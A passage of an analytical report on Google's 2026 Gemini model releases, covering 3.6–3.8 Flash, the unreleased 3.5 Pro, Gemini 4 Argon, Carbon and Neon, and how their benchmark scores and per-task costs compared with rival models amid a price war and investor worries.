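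Customers could avoid the extra cost by choosing a lower thinking level. At its low level, 3.8 Flash scored 52, the same as 3.6 Flash at its high level, while costing about 30% less per task and taking roughly a third of the time. This implies that 3.6 Flash cost about $0.34 per task, far less than its full-price cost in August, so Artificial Analysis probably used the discounted price for both models. If so, the saving came from the new model rather than the discount.

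Flash had also become much better at coding. Shao reports that 3.8 Flash at its high setting solved about 74% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, the benchmark of long programming jobs, about the same as Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting. In July, 3.6 Flash had solved 49%. 3.8 Flash's average cost per task was $2.36, compared with $11.84 for Opus. If the Flash figure uses the discounted price, the cost at full price would be about $4.72, still less than half that of Opus.

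This made releasing 3.5 Pro even harder to justify. Google had reportedly rejected versions of it because they improved too little on Flash, and Flash was now much stronger in the area where Pro was said to be weak.

Google credited part of the progress to long-running AI agents that repeatedly evaluated and refined the Gemini models. In earlier Flash announcements, it had described such loops only for smaller projects, such as building and playing a game. The DeepMind researcher Shunyu Yao called 3.8 Flash "one giant leap for RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Shao cautions that the method may work better on Flash than on larger models. That would be consistent with Flash taking less compute to modify, which matters because agents that try many changes need many training runs.

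### Whether Google cancelled 3.5 Pro

On 7 August, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro and was promoting Gemini 4 instead. A month earlier, they had told clients of industry rumors that 3.5 Pro was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

Two days before Kan and colleagues published their article, Google reorganized DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who had led the laboratory since cofounding it, gave up its day-to-day management, and Kavukcuoglu took over. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a Gemini leader, left to start a company with several senior colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini leader. Kan and colleagues took these changes as a sign that Google's leaders had little confidence in Gemini 4. The changes suggest dissatisfaction with the laboratory's results but don't show what Google had decided about 3.5 Pro.

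Google does not appear to have answered the claim directly. Nearly four weeks later, its website still listed the model as "coming soon", according to Shao. This suggests that Google had not formally cancelled 3.5 Pro, but it is weak evidence that Google was still preparing to release it, because the notice may have been out of date.

Later evidence supports SemiAnalysis about the outcome. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries as recent as November, includes 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, but not 3.5 Pro. Google normally publishes a card when it releases a model, so it almost certainly never released 3.5 Pro. In July, Google was already recommending 3.6 Flash as the replacement for 3.1 Pro, which would have been odd if a new Pro had been weeks away.

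Google may have abandoned 3.5 Pro before 7 August, as SemiAnalysis claimed, or continued testing it until Argon made it unnecessary. Parts of the work may also have gone into later models, though Google has not said so.

### Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon

Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Cybersecurity teams received the model first, and Google used their feedback to adjust the safeguards (*Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs*, 2026). In *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, Schenck (2026) described the model's published scores as highly competitive across a wide range of agent tasks. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October.

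Gemini 4 came sooner than some observers had expected. 9to5Google had predicted November or December, based on Google's past releases. Google first released Argon only ten weeks after announcing the training run in July. If Argon came from that run, the training was probably well advanced in July.

Gemini 4 Argon took the place intended for 3.5 Pro, though Google did not use the Pro name for it. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), called the model Google's flagship and said it came "after months of delays".

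Argon launched at $2 per million input tokens, the same as 3.1 Pro, and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $12 for 3.1 Pro. Argon's introductory prices were due to double to $4 and $20 after 30 November. It would then cost twice as much as 3.1 Pro for input and two thirds more for output.

Google presented Argon as a strong coding model. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google engineers who used it in Antigravity submitted over 35% more code written with agents and undid almost a third fewer changes. The Chrome team used it to separate the browser's basic page-handling code from an old folder of about six million lines, completing months of work in weeks. These results come from Google, which did not report how its engineers would have done with a rival's model.

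Two outside rankings also put Gemini 4 models first. Argon ranked first on Vals AI's index, which covers work in areas such as finance, law, tax and coding. Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), put Carbon first on its Intelligence Index, nine points above Argon. Only selected users could try Carbon at the time.

In August, Kan and colleagues had written that DeepMind's chances of producing a leading model again had "dropped to zero". By this measure, Google proved them wrong in less than 12 weeks. On 3 September, its best model on the Intelligence Index, 3.8 Flash, still ranked tenth. Artificial Analysis then changed most of its tests, so the rise may partly reflect the new selection, but Carbon and its rivals were given the same tests in October.

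The result also fits Pichai's view that Google needed a larger base model to catch up. It doesn't prove that size made the difference, because Google has not published the sizes of its models and may have improved the later stages of training too.

Google lost first place within three weeks of Carbon's release, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon, released on 18 November, ranked third behind those two models, though it scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

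## Prices against OpenAI and Anthropic, and how press and investors reacted

At launch, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a much lower list price than Claude Sonnet 5. But four rivals, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scored higher on the Intelligence Index and cost less per task. Nine days after the launch, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Some journalists thought Google was right to concentrate on cost, while others wrote mainly about the missing Gemini 3.5 Pro. Alphabet's shares fell that week, but investors had bigger worries than the Flash models, including the delay of 3.5 Pro and the cost of data centers.

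### A crowded July

Until June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models scoring 51 or more on the Intelligence Index. By 17 July six companies did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had led since 9 June with 60 points, and the Chinese company Z AI joined the group in mid-June with GLM-5.2, which scored 51.

The other launches came close together. xAI released Grok 4.5 (54) on 8 July. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol (59), Terra (55) and Luna (51). Meta followed with Muse Spark 1.1 (51). On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 (57).

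Google was not among the six. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50, one point too low, and 3.6 Flash was released five days later with the same score. A one-point gap means little, but Google was also ten points behind the leader.

High scores were also getting cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Grok 4.5 scored within a point of the older GPT-5.5 and cost $0.31, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5. Google promoted its model's efficiency less than two weeks after several rivals had become much more efficient.

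### Why companies were watching their token bills

Coding agents had made AI bills hard to predict. In April, Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) reported that Uber had already spent its AI budget for the year. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that his team's computing cost far more than its employees.

Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, Willison (2026) found the overspending unsurprising, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become.

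Some of the use was wasteful. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some had agents do research for hours just to climb an internal ranking. Even if all those tokens had been cached input at 3.6 Flash's launch price, they would have cost $9 million.

PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders* explains why finance departments struggled with these bills. They were used to annual licenses at a fixed price per employee, but a token bill grows with every task an agent performs. In mid-May, Microsoft began canceling most of its internal licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and moving engineers to its own GitHub Copilot tool.

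Other companies looked for cheaper models. OODA Loop's *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* describes tools that automatically switch between several companies' models to save money. In May, Pichai was already promoting Flash as a way to save money. Constantin recalls that he said companies were using up their annual token budgets.

By August, Uber's AI costs had fallen even though its use was still growing, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). Uber had tried open models. It had also begun keeping cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes. Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, says in Rogelberg's *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (2026) that the era of "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, is ending.

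### List prices

Google DeepMind lists the prices of 3.6 Flash and its main rivals in the model card. The table shows what a job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost at those prices. The last column gives the cost if 80% of the input is already cached.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the job | Cost with 80% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
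| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $1.60 | $0.93 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $7.50 | $2.25 | $1.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 | $2.40 | $1.32 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $2.60 | $1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (temporary price) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 | $1.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (standard price) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $4.50 | $2.49 |

On this job, 3.6 Flash costs 41% more than Luna, 13% less than Grok 4.5 and half as much as Sonnet 5 at its standard price. It costs just 15 cents less than 3.5 Flash, because only the output price fell.

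Caching doesn't change the order, though the companies charge for it differently. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all take 90% off cached input. OpenAI and Anthropic also add 25% to the input price when they first store the text, and the last column includes this charge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) describes such a charge as reflecting costs more accurately, because stored text takes up memory whether or not anyone uses it again.

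xAI gives a smaller discount of 75%. It also doubles its prices when a request has more than 200,000 input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). The figures for Grok therefore hold only if the developer spreads the million tokens over at least five requests, as an agent normally would.

### What a task costs

The job in the table is unrealistic because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Agents in particular differ in how many turns they take. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) concludes that the price per token "says almost nothing about what a task costs".

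Artificial Analysis' measurements support this. The next table compares each rival with 3.6 Flash, first on the job above and then on the average Intelligence Index task.

| Model and thinking or effort level | Intelligence Index | Measured cost per task | Cost relative to 3.6 Flash with equal tokens | Measured cost relative to 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (high) | 50 | $0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
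| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | $0.21 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 54 | $0.31 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (max) | 53 | $2.29 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

Grok 4.5 costs 38% less per task than 3.6 Flash, although it looks more expensive on the price list. It uses about 14,000 output tokens per task, compared with 23,000 for 3.6 Flash in a Google chart in The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*. At list prices, those tokens cost 8 cents for Grok 4.5 and 17 cents for 3.6 Flash.

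The rest of the bill, about 23 cents for Grok and 33 cents for Flash, is mostly for input. Grok's input price is higher for both new and cached text, so it probably processed much less text than Flash. Google said it had reduced the number of steps 3.6 Flash takes, but Grok appears to take even fewer.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows the opposite effect. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), it took about three times as many turns as its predecessor on tests of office work, so it cost more per task than Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.8, even though Opus costs two thirds more per token. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* accuses Anthropic of raising prices this way while leaving the token price unchanged. Customers can avoid much of the increase by lowering the effort level, because the model takes about six times as many turns at the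 highest level as at the lowest. The temporary discount would have reduced the $2.29 to about $1.53, still three times the cost of 3.6 Flash.

Muse Spark 1.1 (51 points, $0.26) and GLM-5.2 (51 points, $0.32) also beat 3.6 Flash on both score and cost in Artificial Analysis' July comparison.

Speed was a better reason to choose 3.6 Flash. It took 1.3 minutes per task, while the leading models that Artificial Analysis compared in June took between 1.5 and 13.5 minutes. That comparison came too early to include Luna, Grok 4.5 or Muse Spark 1.1. 3.6 Flash also beat Luna at using a computer and at finding details in long texts. These strengths could justify the extra cost for customers who work with very long documents or whose users are waiting for an answer.

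### The price war after the launch

Any price advantage 3.6 Flash had was short-lived. The table shows how much the main American companies cut their prices in the month after the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Old price (input/output) | New price (input/output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00/$6.00 | $0.20/$1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50/$15.00 | $2.00/$12.00 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00/$15.00 from September | $2.00/$10.00 permanently |
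| 13 August | Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.75/$3.75 until the end of the year |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00/$30.00 | $4.00/$20.00 until at least 21 November |

After OpenAI's price cut, the job with a million input tokens cost 32 cents with Luna, a seventh of the $2.25 it cost with 3.6 Flash. If Luna's token use stayed the same, its average cost on the Intelligence Index fell from 21 cents to about 4. Google's discount two weeks later lowered 3.6 Flash's average to about 25 cents, still six times Luna's.

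At the end of July, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered an even lower price with a new version of its open model V4 Flash. In an Artificial Analysis chart that Willison describes, V4 Flash scored 50 on the index at about 3 cents per task, while 3.6 Flash scored slightly higher but cost far more. Willison still found V4 Flash's drawing of a pelican disappointing.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency. OpenAI used Sol to rewrite some of the software that runs its models, which reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. Together, these gains would lower costs by only about 30%, so the 80% cut must have depended on other savings, a smaller profit margin or both.

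Competition gave OpenAI a reason to accept a smaller margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that OpenAI cut prices three weeks after launch, while such cuts often take months, and that cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on American companies. Google's release probably had little to do with the decision, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on 11 June that OpenAI was considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them.

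While some prices fell, DeepSeek announced on 6 August that it would charge developers more, according to *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026). The same day, OpenAI gave people on its free and cheapest ChatGPT plans unlimited text chats with Luna.

### Was efficiency what customers wanted?

Axios gave the most favorable reading of Google's strategy, arguing that developers and businesses increasingly wanted a choice of models for different jobs and prices rather than one model smarter than all the others. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) attributed Google's emphasis on efficiency to open models and to companies' complaints about their AI budgets.

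The spending at Uber, Meta and Microsoft supports this view of the market, but it is an argument for cheap models in general. 3.6 Flash was not the cheapest model for its score, and customers who cared mainly about cost could get a better deal from OpenAI, xAI or Meta.

Other journalists focused more on Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had not released. Constantin wrote that Google had released three cheap models but "held back the one everyone actually wanted". The Decoder wrote that the announcement's mention of Gemini 4 read like damage control, and that Google had no public model that could compete at the top of the market.

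Google's Logan Kilpatrick replied to critics on X that Google had explicitly aimed for efficiency, ease of use and lower cost, and that performance had improved anyway. This is a reasonable defense of 3.6 Flash, which Google never presented as a flagship, but it doesn't help customers who needed a stronger model and had expected one in June.

Some of those customers posted in *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. A long-time subscriber said that the Flash models were fast and capable for many things but didn't reason well enough, and that 3.1 Pro was getting out of date. Another user said they had achieved more in two months with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, than in a year with Google's subscription.

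People who post in a thread with that title are likely to be unhappy, so it can't be used to judge how common these complaints were. One participant later described using Codex to set up and check a project and Gemini 3.8 Flash for long-running work, where Gemini was cheaper because the developer had a large supply of Google Cloud credits.

The Chinese technology outlet APPSO (2026) collected complaints about value for money and concluded that 3.6 Flash was not capable enough to justify its cost. One user it quoted said that GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort was smarter and cheaper to run. That is plausible, since at maximum effort Sol scored nine points more than 3.6 Flash for about twice the cost, and lower effort levels use fewer tokens.

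APPSO also mentions that the design company Figma and the software company JetBrains endorsed 3.6 Flash, and that the security company Palo Alto Networks and the finance company Ramp praised Flash-Lite. Google chose these customer comments for its announcement, as it did the praise from Hebbia and Harvey.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, dismissed the release with "Gemini who?", according to Axios. Meta's own model beat 3.6 Flash on both score and cost, by a much wider margin on cost.

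Axios also pointed out that no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. This ranking excludes Google's own apps and customers who buy directly from Google, so Gemini's total use was much larger than the ranking suggests. But OpenRouter's customers can switch easily between models, and most were choosing ones from other companies.

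### Investors and the July earnings call

Alphabet's shares fell mostly before the launch. Axios reported that they were down 0.8% at midday on Tuesday 21 July, the day of the release, and nearly 6% since Thursday 16 July, when Bloomberg reported the problems with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Investors were also waiting for Alphabet's quarterly results, due the next day, so Tuesday's drop may have had nothing to do with the new models.

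Alphabet's shares had already lost about 9% since late April, Sophia and Singh reported for Reuters on 21 July in *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*. Investors were worried about the flagship's delay, competition from Chinese open models and the possibility that technology companies were building too many data centers. Alphabet had also announced plans to raise about $85 billion by selling shares. Its stock was still up nearly 13% for the year, the second-best result among the seven largest American technology companies.

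Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Reuters that Google was "missing the boat on AI coding" but that its strategy depended on its whole ecosystem. Google has its own chips, a cloud business and products with a huge number of users, so a weak model hurts it less than it would a company that mainly sells models.

Alphabet reported on 22 July that its cloud revenue had grown 82% from a year earlier, well above the 64% analysts had expected. But the company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Its free cash flow, the money left after expenses and investment, turned negative. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said search revenue was slightly below expectations, which added to doubts about whether the spending would pay off.

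Alphabet's shares fell more than 3% in after-hours trading, according to Sophia and Cai in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*. Because there was so much other news that day, the fall doesn't show what investors thought of 3.6 Flash. Sophia and Cai link investors' unease to the delay of 3.5 Pro, the departure of several executives and rising costs.

On the earnings call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Pichai whether Gemini could keep competing with the best models. Pichai said Google was still at the frontier in many respects, though it needed to improve at agentic coding. Ross Sandler of Barclays raised similar concerns about the pace of releases. Sophia and Cai described Pichai's tone as unusually defensive.

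Pichai relied heavily on Flash in his answer. He said 3.6 Flash had gained more than ten points on a coding benchmark while using fewer tokens, and that Flash models powered customer-service agents, data analysis and security products. The coding gain he cited matches DeepSWE, where the new model's improvement was unusually large. His point about products was more relevant to investors, because a company can build a profitable product on a model that doesn't lead the rankings.

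The 82% rise in Google's cloud revenue is weak evidence of demand for its own models. Part of the growth came from Google's chip business, which has multibillion-dollar agreements with Anthropic and Meta. When customers choose Claude over Gemini, Google can still earn money from the chips that run Claude.
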